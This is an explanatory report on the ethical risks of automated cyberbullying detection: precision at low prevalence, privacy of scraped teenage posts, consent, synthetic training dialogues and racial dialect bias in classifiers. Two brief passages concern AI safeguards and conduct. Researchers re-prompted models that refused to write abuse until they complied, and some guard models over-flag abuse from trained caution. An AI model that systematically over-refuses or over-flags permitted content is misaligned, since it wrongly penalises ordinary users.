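# Ethical Risks of Automated Cyberbullying Detection: Privacy, Over-Removal and Chilling Effects

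## How cyberbullying detection works and how it goes wrong

Automated cyberbullying detection uses software to find messages in which people torment others online. Social networks, game companies and schools run such software because their users write more than any staff could read. The program scores each post, chat line or document for how likely it is to be abusive, and a high score triggers an alert to a teacher, a warning to the writer or the removal of the post. The idea is older than social media. *Tackling Online Abuse* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, 2019) traces the field's first published dataset to 1997. It held 1,222 private messages to the owners of controversial websites, 7.5% of them labelled as insulting or abusive.

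Automated cyberbullying detection is contentious because bullying is rare compared with ordinary talk and often hard to tell from it. The software has to scan a great deal of harmless writing, some of it private, and it sometimes misclassifies what it scans. It may remove a joke between friends, or miss abuse and leave a child to face it without help.

### What makes a message bullying

*Automatic monitoring of cyberbullying on social networking sites* (Van Royen, Poels and colleagues, 2014) adopts a widely used definition from Smith and colleagues (2008), under which cyberbullying is aggression through electronic media that is intentional, repeated over time, and directed at a victim who "cannot easily defend him or herself". In practice, researchers relax the last two criteria a little, so the term usually means aggression through digital media that is meant to hurt someone and is typically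 repeated and aimed at a person with less power.

Hate speech overlaps with cyberbullying but is distinct from it. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* that hate speech attacks a group for a characteristic such as religion or ethnicity, and that a single sentence can qualify. Toxic language is a broader category. It is language rude enough to drive people out of a conversation, and it may have no target. Cyberbullying targets a particular person and continues over time. Huang and colleagues also note that many computational studies treat any offensive post as cyberbullying, and many of the later problems begin with this confusion.

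The elements of cyberbullying have become harder to define. The European Commission's *Action plan against cyberbullying* (2026) refers to behaviour with the "primary intention or effect" of repeatedly humiliating, excluding or harming someone, so a series of jokes can count even if the people making them meant no harm. A single post may count as repetition because others can keep sharing it. Power online can come from a larger following, better technical skills or possession of an embarrassing picture, not only from physical strength or popularity at school.

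It can be hard to tell from a single message whether it is bullying. Milosevic, Van Royen and Davis (2022) observe in *Artificial Intelligence to Address Cyberbullying, Harassment and Abuse* that friends call each other "bitch" in affection, and a program that has learned the word as an insult will flag them. Other bullying contains no offensive words. Some girls on Instagram used to post photographs of themselves together and tag a girl they had not invited, so that she would see what she had missed. A program that flagged every tag on an absent person would catch this bullying, but it would also flag anyone who tagged a friend who couldn't come. Milosevic and colleagues also mention a photograph of a tombstone with the comment "you belong here", which is abusive only when the picture and words are taken together.

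*The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) explains why better reading of the words will not close this gap. Most platform rules depend on what the writer meant, and a short text is only weak evidence of that. The paper gives the example of a sentence in which someone threatens to kill a housemate for leaving the dishes again. ToxicBERT, a classifier (a program that scores how likely a message is to belong to a category such as bullying), marks the sentence as a threat. The sentence alone does not show whether the threat is serious, so a human reader relies on context. Knowing how housemates talk, the reader would probably take it as a joke, but would no longer do so after learning that the writer had hit the housemate last week.

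Wang and colleagues then looked at how researchers had prepared training data for classifiers. Of 42 papers that introduced datasets of online abuse, 20 mentioned intent in connection with labelling and 15 gave labellers any context. Only three did both and also addressed who the target was. Wang and colleagues concede that a platform could judge by observable harm instead of intent, which is roughly what the Commission's word "effect" allows. The platform would then lack evidence of harm instead, since a message seldom records how its target felt on reading it.

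Mishra and colleagues, however, call cyberbullying a classic case of direct, explicit abuse that is relatively easy for people and machines to spot, and they cite a cyberbullying dataset on which annotators agreed 93% of the time. That agreement shows that people recognise an insult aimed at a person, but not that they can tell whether the insults were repeated or whether the target could defend themselves.

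### From a pile of posts to a flag

Building a detector starts with collecting examples, and most researchers have gathered public posts without asking the people who wrote them. Because abuse is rare in a random sample, researchers often search for known swear words instead, which produces a collection that does not resemble real conversation. In one set of about 25,000 tweets that Mishra and colleagues describe, annotators judged 5% racist, 76% offensive but not racist, and only 19% clean. Such a collection contains few harmless messages for a classifier to learn from, and even fewer harmless messages with rough language.

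Next, people label the examples. Several annotators usually read each message and the majority label is kept, which can discard the judgement of the only annotator who knows the slang. Context is also lost at this stage. Mishra and colleagues report that the annotators of a well-known Twitter dataset took the surrounding discussion into account when they marked some innocuous-looking tweets as sexist, but the published dataset left the discussion out. A classifier is then trained on innocuous-looking tweets labelled as abuse, without the context that explains the label.

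A developer then trains a classifier on the labelled examples. Early programs matched messages against lists of words. Later ones counted words and phrases and learned from the labels how much weight to give each. From the mid-2010s, neural networks took word order and some context into account. All of these return a score, but someone must still choose the threshold, the score above which the system acts, and the action it takes. The mildest action is prompting the writer to reconsider. A platform can also hide a post, remove it or suspend the account, and a school or parent may get an alert. Finding content with software before any user reports it is called proactive detection, while moderating content only after a report is called reactive moderation.

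Large language models had changed most of these steps by 2026. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are used to write and label training examples, judge messages, summarise evidence and explain decisions for human reviewers, and audit the results. The largest practical difference is that developers no longer have to train a classifier for every rule. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a text is unsafe. The developer supplies a written policy and the model applies it directly, so a school could change its definition of bullying and enforce the new one the same day. However, according to the trade outlet TechInformed, OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that classifiers trained on many labelled examples can still do better on some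 complex risks, and that cost and delay make constant use difficult. Kath and colleagues describe the usual compromise, in which a small, fast model screens everything and a large one checks only the doubtful cases.

Researchers also use language models to write training data. One collection, SynBullying, consists of conversations among eleven invented teenagers: a victim, two bullies and four supporters on each side. This avoids involving real children. In *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026) tested how realistic such conversations are by comparing them with "authentic" ones. The synthetic conversations reproduced the broad structure, including who attacks whom, but the details depended on the model. GPT-4o toned the abuse down, Grok-2 exaggerated it, and Llama 3.3 came closest but blurred the differences between the roles. The comparison is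 weakened by the fact that the "authentic" conversations were also staged, with teenagers acting out assigned roles in four prepared scenarios.

Language models can detect some things that older classifiers could not. Huang and colleagues argue that models able to process a long text can follow an exchange over time and distinguish a single outburst from a campaign. But Kath and colleagues cite experiments in which the same model labelled a sentence harmful under one wording of the instructions and neutral under another. They also cite work that found opposite biases in different families of models. Some under-reported abuse, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 over-reported it, probably because their developers had trained them to be cautious. Those two models are several generations old, and newer ones may err less. Still, changing the model can probably move the line between banter and abuse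 even when the written rule stays the same.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is shifting some content moderation from people to AI. The public radio station WYSU (2025) reported the company's statement that language models were starting to outperform people in "select policy areas", and that it used them to clear posts very unlikely to break its rules. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company planned to rely less on outside moderators. Meta promised to keep human reviewers. In a post quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, its examples of work better suited to machines were repetitive reviews of graphic content, drug sales and scams, and did not include bullying. *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classed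 the plan as a hazard, meaning a credible risk rather than a harm that had already happened, and named wrongful censorship and missed abuse as the dangers.

### Why a good classifier can be wrong most of the time

Suppose people send 1,000,000 messages on a platform and 1,000 of them are bullying. A system catches 90% of the bullying and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 messages. It therefore flags 900 bullying messages and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 8% of its flags are correct.

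That share is the system's precision. It depends on the prevalence *p* (the share of all messages that are bullying), the detection rate *d* (the share of bullying that the system catches) and the false positive rate *f* (the share of harmless messages that it flags):

precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The numerator is the share of all messages that the system flags correctly, and the denominator is the share that it flags, correctly or not. The table keeps the detection rate at 90% and varies the other values. Two rows use prevalence figures from samples that Mishra and colleagues list, in which annotators found harassment in 0.87% of posts on the gaming site Kongregate and 3.3% on MySpace.

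| Setting | Bullying per 1,000,000 messages | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Same platform, fewer false positives | 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| Prevalence as in the Kongregate sample | 8,700 | 1% | 7,830 | 9,913 | 44% |
| Prevalence as in the MySpace sample | 33,000 | 1% | 29,700 | 9,670 | 75% |
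| Test set that is half abuse | 500,000 | 1% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

The same classifier can therefore score very well in a research paper and be wrong in nine out of ten of its flags in a school. The table also shows that reducing false positives improves precision more than catching more bullying does. If the system in the first row caught every case of bullying, its precision would rise only to 9%. Cutting its false positive rate tenfold would raise precision to 47%, which still leaves more than half the flags wrong. The easy way to make that cut is to raise the threshold for flagging, but the system then misses more bullying.

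At a false-positive rate of 1%, a pupil who writes 100 harmless messages a week can expect about one to be wrongly flagged each week. This rate varies between people. Several classifiers, for example, flag African American English more often than other English.

The first system can still help moderators. A moderator who reads its flags finds one real case in every twelve messages, compared with one in every thousand when reading at random. Van Royen and colleagues defend low precision as an acceptable trade-off for missing few cases when people check the flags. But 8% precision would be indefensible in a system that deleted posts or wrote to parents without human review.

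### What an error costs

The choice of threshold follows from how bad each kind of error is. Let P be the probability that a given message is abusive. If the system leaves the message alone, the expected cost is P times the cost of a false negative, a missed case of abuse. If it flags the message, the expected cost is (1 − P) times the cost of a false positive, a harmless message flagged. Flagging is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, and a line of algebra turns that into a rule:

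flag if P > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. By the same reasoning, the system with 9,990 wrong flags and 900 right ones does more good than harm only if a missed case is more than eleven times as bad as a false flag. That may well be true when a flag sends a quiet note to a trained counsellor, but it is much harder to believe when a flag leads to suspension from school.

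The rule holds only if a correct flag prevents all of the harm, and often it won't. A post may have done its damage before anyone removes it, and a clumsy intervention can make the bully angrier. Flagging calls for more caution when the response is less effective. If the action prevents only a third of the harm, the second term in the denominator shrinks to a third of its size, and the threshold in the nine-to-one case rises from 10% to 25%.

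It also assumes that P is a real probability of bullying, but scores often aren't. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) explains that Perspective, a widely used scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, estimates the share of people who would find a comment toxic. Eighty per cent of readers may find a message toxic even though it is a private joke.

How much weight to give each kind of error is a moral judgement, whoever makes it, and the errors affect different people. A false positive harms the writer, while a false negative harms the target. Often nobody states these judgements openly. Milosevic and colleagues criticise a classifier whose designers ranked sexual and appearance-based abuse as high in severity, racial abuse as medium and insults to intelligence as low, partly because the first two contained similar swear words. A child whose classmates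 have called her stupid every day for a year would come last under that ranking. A platform that deals first with the most widely seen posts makes a similar judgement, since a child bullied by five people in a small group must then wait.

Van Royen and colleagues wrote to 179 specialists in cyberbullying, and 50 replied. Most favoured automatic monitoring on condition that an effective response followed a flag, and many wanted adolescents to know about the system and keep their privacy. Opponents worried about "Big Brother" surveillance, software that could not recognise teasing, and teenagers never learning to cope by themselves. The sample was small and made up of volunteers from one field, most of them researchers, and it included no adolescents. Still, whether detection is desirable seems to depend partly on who receives the alert.

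### The duty to protect and its price

Cyberbullying is a serious harm. About one in six European children aged 11 to 15 report being bullied online, according to the European Commission, and the number of victims rose by about a quarter between 2018 and 2022. Victims have a higher risk of anxiety, depression, self-harm and suicidal behaviour. These are associations, and some of the children may have been unhappy before the bullying began, but few people who work with victims would see that as a reason to wait. Several of Van Royen's experts wanted software that does not depend on a report, because victims often ask nobody for help.

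Kiritchenko and colleagues include this duty among eight principles that recur in 36 sets of AI guidelines. A system should respect privacy, treat groups fairly, withstand failure and attack, and be open enough for people to understand its decisions. Humans should stay in control of it, and someone should be accountable for what it does. Its makers should behave as responsible professionals and promote human values. The list is useful for checking that nothing is missing, but it gives no guidance on what to do when the principles conflict. Such conflicts are constant in abuse detection, and most concern over-removal, chilling effects and privacy.

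Over-removal is the removal of speech that the rules allow. It happens when a platform acts on a false positive, and it can affect the people the rules are meant to protect. Kiritchenko and colleagues recount complaints from Black activists that Facebook had deleted their posts about their own experiences of racism. Such posts are often counter-speech, which quotes or names abuse to oppose it and therefore uses many of the same words.

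A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful speech because they fear being watched, punished or attacked. It is far easier to assert than to measure, because it leaves no record of the messages people chose not to write, whereas posts deleted through over-removal can in principle be counted and restored. Both monitoring and bullying can cause it. A pupil may avoid writing about depression because the school's software scans her documents, and another may stop posting because classmates mock everything she posts. Kiritchenko and colleagues therefore do not treat free speech and protection from abuse as simple opposites, because people whom threats have driven out of a discussion have lost their freedom to speak in it.

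The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's concept of contextual integrity defines privacy in a way that covers posts anyone can read. On her account, information is misused when it flows against the norms of the setting where someone shared it, even if it was never secret. Those norms cover who passes on what kind of information, about whom, to whom and on what terms. A teenager who posts a rude joke on an open page expects classmates to see it, and perhaps a stranger or two. Researchers compiling a dataset and school administrators are different recipients with different purposes, and the page being open does not by itself make it acceptable to pass the joke to them.

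Kiritchenko and colleagues describe some technical remedies that keep the text on the user's own device. These limit what a company stores, but they don't settle who should receive a flag when it leaves the device for a parent or a head teacher. A harder problem is that accuracy and privacy conflict. To tell teasing from bullying, a system needs the earlier messages, the relationship between the two people and some idea of who holds power over whom. Clearing the housemate who joked about the dishes, for example, would require someone to read the rest of the conversation. Wang and colleagues recommend giving annotators and models more of this context, and they admit that doing so raises privacy concerns.

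## Teenagers' posts collected as training data without consent

The best training examples for a bullying classifier are messages that young people actually wrote to and about each other. Labelled examples are scarce, so new teams have kept reusing the same few collections of copied web pages, and some were still using posts from the early 2010s a decade later.

### What the researchers copied

Kelly Reynolds, April Kontostathis and Lynne Edwards released one of these collections in 2011, and *Chinese Cyberbullying Detection* (2025) counts it as the first English dataset for detecting cyberbullying. It came from Formspring, a now-closed website where people invited questions about themselves and visitors could ask anonymously. According to *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020), the team randomly picked 50 of 18,554 users, and three people judged each question and answer for signs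 of bullying. This gave 12,773 question-and-answer pairs, an average of about 255 per user, so the dataset contains long records of 50 people's exchanges.

Reynolds and colleagues described Formspring's users as mostly teenagers and college students, so the 50 whose pages they collected very probably included minors. The team used a crawler, a program that copies one page after another without contacting the people who wrote them. Removing account names would not have hidden much, since anyone in a user's class would recognise them from 255 answers about their friends, school and opinions. Yi and Zubiaga (2022), in *Session-based Cyberbullying Detection in Social Media*, list a public website as the source of the data. Their table of datasets records size, year, collection method and who did the labelling, but has no column for consent or anonymisation.

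For *Automatic Detection of Cyberbullying in Social Media Text*, Van Hee, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) copied a number of profiles from Ask.fm, a similar site that was popular with teenagers, in April and October 2013. They kept 113,698 posts in English and 78,387 in Dutch. Unlike many teams, they did not search for swear words, so the share of posts related to bullying is realistic, at under 5% in English and 7% in Dutch. This also meant that some 181,600 of the posts they copied were ordinary conversation.

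The Ask.fm team wanted to catch signs of bullying from everyone involved, so linguists also marked the writer of each relevant post as harasser, victim or bystander. A child who answered an insult in 2013 may therefore be labelled "victim" in the data. Before training, the team replaced links and replies addressed to particular accounts, which removed some names but not those that people typed into their sentences. As an example of defamation, the paper prints a rumour that someone else wrote about a girl's love life.

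Van Hee and colleagues say that teenagers generally favour automatic monitoring as long as it respects their privacy and autonomy. They cite a survey by Van Royen and colleagues, but it covered specialists and included no adolescents.

The Instagram data reveal more about people's relationships. In *Prediction of Cyberbullying Incidents on the Instagram Social Network*, Hosseinmardi, Mattson and colleagues (2015) started from one random account and moved from user to user until they had 41,000, of whom about 25,000 had public profiles. From the public profiles they collected about 3.2 million posts with their comments, along with records of who followed whom and who had liked what. They then randomly selected 2,218 threads with at least 15 comments and at least one swear word, and paid crowd workers to read each thread beside its photograph. By majority vote, the workers labelled about 30%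 of the threads as bullying.

Later users of this dataset received much more than the text. According to *Improving Cyberbullying Detection with User Interaction* (Ge, Cheng and Liu, 2021), it identifies each commenter and includes the accounts they follow, the accounts that follow them, and comments they left on earlier threads. Ge and colleagues fed the usernames into their model and used the old comments to capture personality traits, citing research that connects bullying with hostility and neuroticism. The old comments improved detection, but people who once commented on a stranger's photograph probably did not expect researchers to use those comments to assess their personality.

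It is unclear how many of these people were minors. *Detection of Cyberbullying Incidents on the Instagram Social Network* (2015), an earlier paper by the same group, reports that many of the threads in a smaller sample belonged to singers, other celebrities and tattoo artists. The Instagram set probably reflects school life less than the other two sets do, although teenagers may well have been among the commenters.

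Ten years later, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SCCD*, published 677 threads with 38,999 comments from the Chinese network Weibo. They deleted the names of tagged users and encrypted account numbers, a clear improvement on the earlier dataset, which identified every commenter. But the files still include each user's gender, location, follower count and self-written profile description, along with the full text of every post and the time it appeared, to the second. The ethics statement covers Weibo's terms of service and the removal of identifying details, but not consent. The user records have no field for age, so they don't show how many of the writers were children.

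Progress may be slow partly because researchers have rarely discussed the problem. In *Cyberbullying Detection*, Philipo, Sarwatt and colleagues (2024) compared ten earlier surveys of the research and credited only two with covering ethics and privacy.

### The argument that the posts were public

Researchers who collect data this way usually reply that the posts were already public, which is a serious argument. Someone who writes on an open page has accepted that strangers may read it, and a researcher who does so deprives them of nothing. Asking tens of thousands of people for permission is impractical, and the research is meant to protect children in the same position as those in the data. People who don't want strangers reading their posts can also make their profiles private, as 39% of the Instagram users found by Hosseinmardi and colleagues had done.

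*How Do Chinese People View Cyberbullying?* collected 69,141 Weibo posts and stated that "there were no ethical issues to address" because the posts were public and the researchers disclosed no identities. Ethics committees sometimes accept a more careful version of this argument. *Exploring challenges in later-life relationships* analysed questions that people had sent to counselling websites. With the approval of Masaryk University's ethics committee, the researchers did not obtain written consent because people had posted their questions understanding that the public could read them. This version depends on what the writers understood, which researchers can check.

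American law gives the argument some support. *Web Scraping for Research* (Brown, Gruen and colleagues, 2024) reports that courts have declined to treat copying openly accessible pages as hacking, and that one federal court found that breaking a website's terms was not enough to make a researcher criminally liable. But these disputes over copying pages are between the website and whoever copies it, and the teenager who wrote the posts is not a party.

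The word "public" also often describes how easily researchers can access data. *Cyberbullying severity detection* says Twitter is popular in research partly because most of its material is open, whereas privacy settings put much of Facebook out of reach. Instagram profiles were public by default when Hosseinmardi's team copied them, so an open profile is weak evidence that its owner had thought about who might read it, let alone keep a copy.

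### What writers expect, and whether they can be found

Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users for *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018). Nearly two thirds had not known that researchers sometimes use public tweets, and about as many thought that researchers should not do so without permission. Their answers varied with who was doing the research, what it was about and how the results would appear. This is roughly what the theory of contextual integrity would predict, since people were judging a particular use of their tweets and not just whether the tweets were public. The findings undermine the assumption that people who post in public have knowingly agreed to research, but the sample was small and made up of adults recruited online, so it gives no direct evidence about what a fourteen-year-old on Ask.fm expected.

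The promise not to disclose identities is also hard to keep. If a paper quotes a post word for word, a reader can search for the quote online and may find the original page, with the writer's name on it. John Ayers and colleagues tested this in *Don't quote me* (2018), using medical research articles that had analysed tweets. They found that 72% of the articles quoted at least one tweet, and that searching for the quoted words led to the writer 84% of the time. Yang and colleagues encrypted the account numbers in their Weibo data, but the data include the full text and exact time of each post, so a search may well identify the writers anyway.

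A published paper can simply paraphrase the posts it quotes so that they are harder to trace. *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021), a study of how people abuse chatbots, did this with examples from one of its sources. Paraphrasing a training set would spoil it, because the classifier has to learn the spellings and slang that make a sentence searchable. Older posts do have some protection. Formspring, for example, has closed, so a search for one of its posts is less likely to lead anywhere, though old classmates would still recognise each other.

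Datasets can also retain posts that users have since deleted or made private. Hosseinmardi's team selected 1,203 Instagram threads and collected their comments, but when the team went back for the photographs, only 998 were still available. In the other cases, about one in six, somebody had deleted the thread or account or made the profile private. People delete posts because they regret them or because the posts hurt somebody, so the deleted material is often what its writers or targets most wanted removed.

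Cercas Curry and colleagues describe two ways of sharing data. A team can publish only the posts' identification numbers, so that others must fetch the text from the platform and cannot retrieve posts that no longer exist. This respects deletion, but the dataset shrinks over time. In one well-known set of about 16,000 tweets, only around 4,000 remained. Alternatively, a team can remove names and share the text itself, which keeps experiments repeatable but gives writers no way to withdraw their posts. The choice is particularly awkward for research on abuse because offensive tweets are the most likely to disappear, and a dataset without the deleted posts gradually loses the bullying it was meant to contain.

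Some of the people in these datasets never posted anything. A target whose classmates discuss her on someone else's page cannot make that page private, and she may not know it exists. Bystanders have a similar problem, since a comment on a friend's public Instagram photograph is public even if the commenter's own profile is private. In bullying, the person exposed is often not the person who chose to publish, which weakens the argument that posts can be collected without consent because they are public.

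### What European law requires

Public posts that contain information about an identifiable person are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so anyone who copies them for research needs a legal ground. Consent is one of six. A university can often rely instead on a task in the public interest, and a private body on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against those of the people concerned, especially children. Cercas Curry and colleagues therefore overstate the requirement when they write that the GDPR "generally requires explicit consent".

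The rules are stricter for information about health, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, which bullying posts often contain. Research can qualify for an exception if EU or national law provides one. Another exception covers facts that a person has "manifestly made public", but it applies only to what people reveal about themselves, so it doesn't cover an Ask.fm post in which a classmate outs a boy.

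Researchers must also tell people when they hold data about them. They can skip this if it would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, as it might with 25,000 Instagram users, but they must then protect people's interests in other ways, such as by publishing a notice. They should collect only the data they need for the research and use coded or anonymous data where they can. The law still applies to coded data if someone could reasonably trace the people in it.

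Three of the four collections predate the GDPR and the fourth comes from China, so the regulation is better used here as a standard for comparison than as grounds for an accusation. By that standard, gathering lists of followers and old comments in case they proved useful would be at least as hard to defend as the missing consent forms.

### The objection that asking spoils the data

Cercas Curry and colleagues also give a scientific reason for not asking for consent. People may be less abusive if they know that a conversation isn't private, so requiring informed consent could leave researchers with data that contains too little abuse to be useful. A classifier trained on such data might miss the abuse that children actually receive.

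The effect is plausible, but *ConvAbuse* does not test it, even though its figures seem at first to support it. The dataset combines conversations with three chatbots. One of them, CarbonBot, tried to sell carbon offsets and told its users that it recorded conversations for research. Labellers marked its users' messages as abusive 6.7% of the time, compared with 27.2% for Alana, a social chatbot, and 21.2% for ELIZA, an imitation psychotherapist. The researchers attributed the difference to how they selected conversations, because they had used lists of abusive words to choose those with Alana and ELIZA but took everything from CarbonBot. People may also talk differently to a sales assistant.

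Even if the effect is large, it matters mainly for deciding when researchers should ask for consent. A warning beforehand can change what people write, but a request made after the messages exist can only change which ones the researchers receive.

### Donated messages

Afsaneh Razi, Pamela Wisniewski and colleagues asked Americans aged 13 to 21 to download their Instagram data and donate it, with a parent's permission if they were under 18. The donors then reviewed their private conversations and marked those that had made them feel uncomfortable or unsafe. *Getting Meta* (Ali, Razi and colleagues, 2023), one paper from the project, draws on 172 donors who had labelled 28,725 conversations containing about 4.2 million messages.

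Donation has advantages over scraping besides consent. The messages are labelled by someone who was in the conversation and knows whether "bitch" was meant affectionately, which a crowd worker can't tell from the words alone. Donors can also share private messages, which a crawler can't reach. Unlike live scanning of private messages, donation happens once, at the donor's initiative.

Data donation does not secure everyone's consent. Each conversation includes at least one other person, and donors contributed an average of 167 conversations each, so the people who were never asked must greatly outnumber those who agreed. They had also written in private, which gives them a stronger complaint than someone whose public Ask.fm page a researcher copied. The volunteers are also unlikely to be typical. Teenagers who bully others have little reason to hand over the evidence, and those who fear their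 parents' questions may not want to ask for their signature. Private conversations are too sensitive to post online for other teams to download, so outsiders will find it hard to check the results.

### Bullying as a school exercise

For *Creating a WhatsApp Dataset to Study Pre-teen Cyberbullying* (2018), Rachele Sprugnoli and colleagues avoided using real victims by working with Italian schools to have pupils aged 12 and 13 act out bullying. The pupils used WhatsApp groups, whose messages outsiders cannot collect afterwards, and each played the victim, the bully or a supporter of one or the other. Kazemi and colleagues, who later used an English version of the chats, describe the four scenarios that prompted them: a shy boy invites his classmates to his ballet performance, a good student reports others for bringing cigarettes to school, a parent's intervention leads to more homework for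 the whole class, and a video of a pupil's awkward dancing spreads online.

Everyone in such a chat knows that it is for research, and the data contains no stranger's secrets. The researchers also know who is playing which part, which is seldom clear in a scraped thread. But the objection about observed behaviour fully applies here, because pupils who know that adults will read the chat may hold back, or they may enjoy the licence to swear and overdo it. Nobody has a history with the invented victim or a reason to hurt him. The collection is also tiny, at ten chats and 2,192 messages. The exercise carries some risk too, because a twelve-year-old who plays the victim has to read insults from classmates she will sit beside the next day.

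### Dialogues written by language models

Language models can generate as many conversations as a researcher wants without exposing any child to them. Kazemi and colleagues report earlier work in which classifiers trained on such dialogues performed nearly as well as those trained on human ones. Their own comparison of September 2026 used the pupils' chats and 40 synthetic conversations each from GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3, based on the same four situations. When a model refused to write the abuse, the dataset's creators repeated the request until they had enough conversations.

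Three experts then read excerpts without knowing which were synthetic. They recognised bullying in all the excerpts from the pupils, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3, but in only two thirds of those from GPT-4o. Grok-2's bullies swore more than four times as often as the pupils who played bullies. A developer could correct for differences like these by choosing another model or mixing several.

The larger problem is that the models portray the victim's supporters as more defensive than the pupils in that role were. Those pupils gave more orders and made more accusations than any other group, including the bullies. About a quarter of their messages were defensive or apologetic, compared with 71% in the synthetic dialogues from GPT-4o and 99% in those from Grok-2. The pupils also joked in about 5% of their messages, while their synthetic counterparts almost never did. A classifier trained on such dialogues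 may learn that anyone who attacks or jokes is on the bullies' side, and it could then flag a girl who tells her friend's bully to get lost.

These figures warrant some caution. GPT models classified messages as jokes or defence, and GPT-4o also labelled the harmful messages in all the synthetic dialogues, including its own. The three models that wrote the dialogues date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may imitate teenagers better. Above all, the ten reference chats were staged, so even a perfect match would only show that a model can imitate twelve-year-olds acting in a school exercise. Donated conversations would make a stronger test because their writers were not acting, but most of those writers never agreed to take part.

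## Classifiers that mark African American English as offensive

The people who label training data can misread messages. The best-documented case concerns African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and that has its own grammar and vocabulary. A speaker may leave out "is" ("She at practice") or use two negatives where standard English has one ("I ain't seen nobody"). Both are grammatical in AAE.

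In 2019, two research teams found that classifiers trained on popular Twitter datasets flagged African American English much more often than other English. The teams studied hate speech and offensive language rather than cyberbullying specifically, but bullying detectors are trained on the same kind of labels.

### The studies of 2019

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) used dialect as a proxy for race, because Twitter profiles don't usually list their owners' race. It estimated dialect with software by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, who matched about 60 million geotagged tweets to census figures on the race and ethnicity of local residents. The software uses the word patterns it learned for each group to estimate the probability that a new tweet is in AAE or "white-aligned" English.

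Sap and colleagues compared these probabilities with the labels in two datasets. In one, with about 25,000 tweets, the probability of AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive", where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the other, with about 100,000 tweets, its correlation with the label "abusive" was 0.35.

They then trained a classifier on each dataset. Among tweets that labellers had considered inoffensive, the first classifier marked 46.3% of those in AAE and 9.0% of the white-aligned ones as offensive. For the second, which wrongly marked tweets as abusive, the figures were 26.0% and 4.5%. The first classifier was also more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), because labellers had called nearly all the AAE tweets offensive and a classifier that did the same almost always matched their labels. A developer who compared only accuracy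 would have concluded that the classifier worked better for AAE speakers.

The 46.3% figure is probably based on very few tweets. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) split the same data in the same way, and its test set had only 49 AAE tweets labeled harmless. In the second dataset, about 29% of the AAE tweets were labeled harmless, so the figures for that dataset are more reliable.

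The best-known finding of Sap and colleagues is that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive. This comes from a separate test on 56 million tweets that nobody had labelled for abuse. In another test, on 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their own race in a survey, the classifiers were about 1.5 times as likely to mark a Black author's tweet as offensive as a white author's.

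Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, examined five Twitter datasets, including the 25,000-tweet set, which Davidson had helped create. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on each dataset, then ran the classifiers on tweets by people whose language Blodgett's software placed firmly in the Black-aligned or white-aligned group. The table gives their main results.

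| Training data and its labellers | Label | Black-aligned tweets given the label | White-aligned tweets given the label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist and sexist tweets, labelled by researchers (2016) | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Same | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Similar tweets, labelled by activists (2016) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| The 25,000-tweet set, labelled by crowd workers (2017) | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
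| Same | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Harassment, labelled by researchers (2017) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| The 100,000-tweet set, labelled by crowd workers (2018) | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Same | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The one ratio below 1 means little, since that classifier found almost no racism in either group. Most of its racist training examples were anti-Muslim. The activists' row is more surprising because feminist and anti-racist campaigners labelled those tweets, yet the resulting classifier still marked Black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often. Labellers can apparently misread a group's dialect even when they mean well towards the group.

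### How a misreading becomes a pattern

The problem can start when tweets are collected, before anyone labels them. Researchers who search for slurs and swear words also collect tweets by people who use some of those words casually. Davidson and colleagues think this is why AAE is over-represented in the 25,000-tweet set.

Crowd workers then judge each tweet on its own. A worker who doesn't know the dialect may take "I saw his ass yesterday" for an insult, although in AAE it means "I saw him yesterday". Davidson and colleagues point out that 48% of the workers who labelled the 100,000-tweet set were in Venezuela, and that the set's creators did not consider whether these workers knew enough English for the task.

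If most workers make the same mistake, it becomes the label, and the classifier learns from the features that distinguish tweets labelled offensive from the rest. These include words such as "ass" and, where harmless AAE is scarce in the data, can include spellings and grammar that merely appear near such words. Sap and colleagues reported that Perspective, Google's scoring service, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%.

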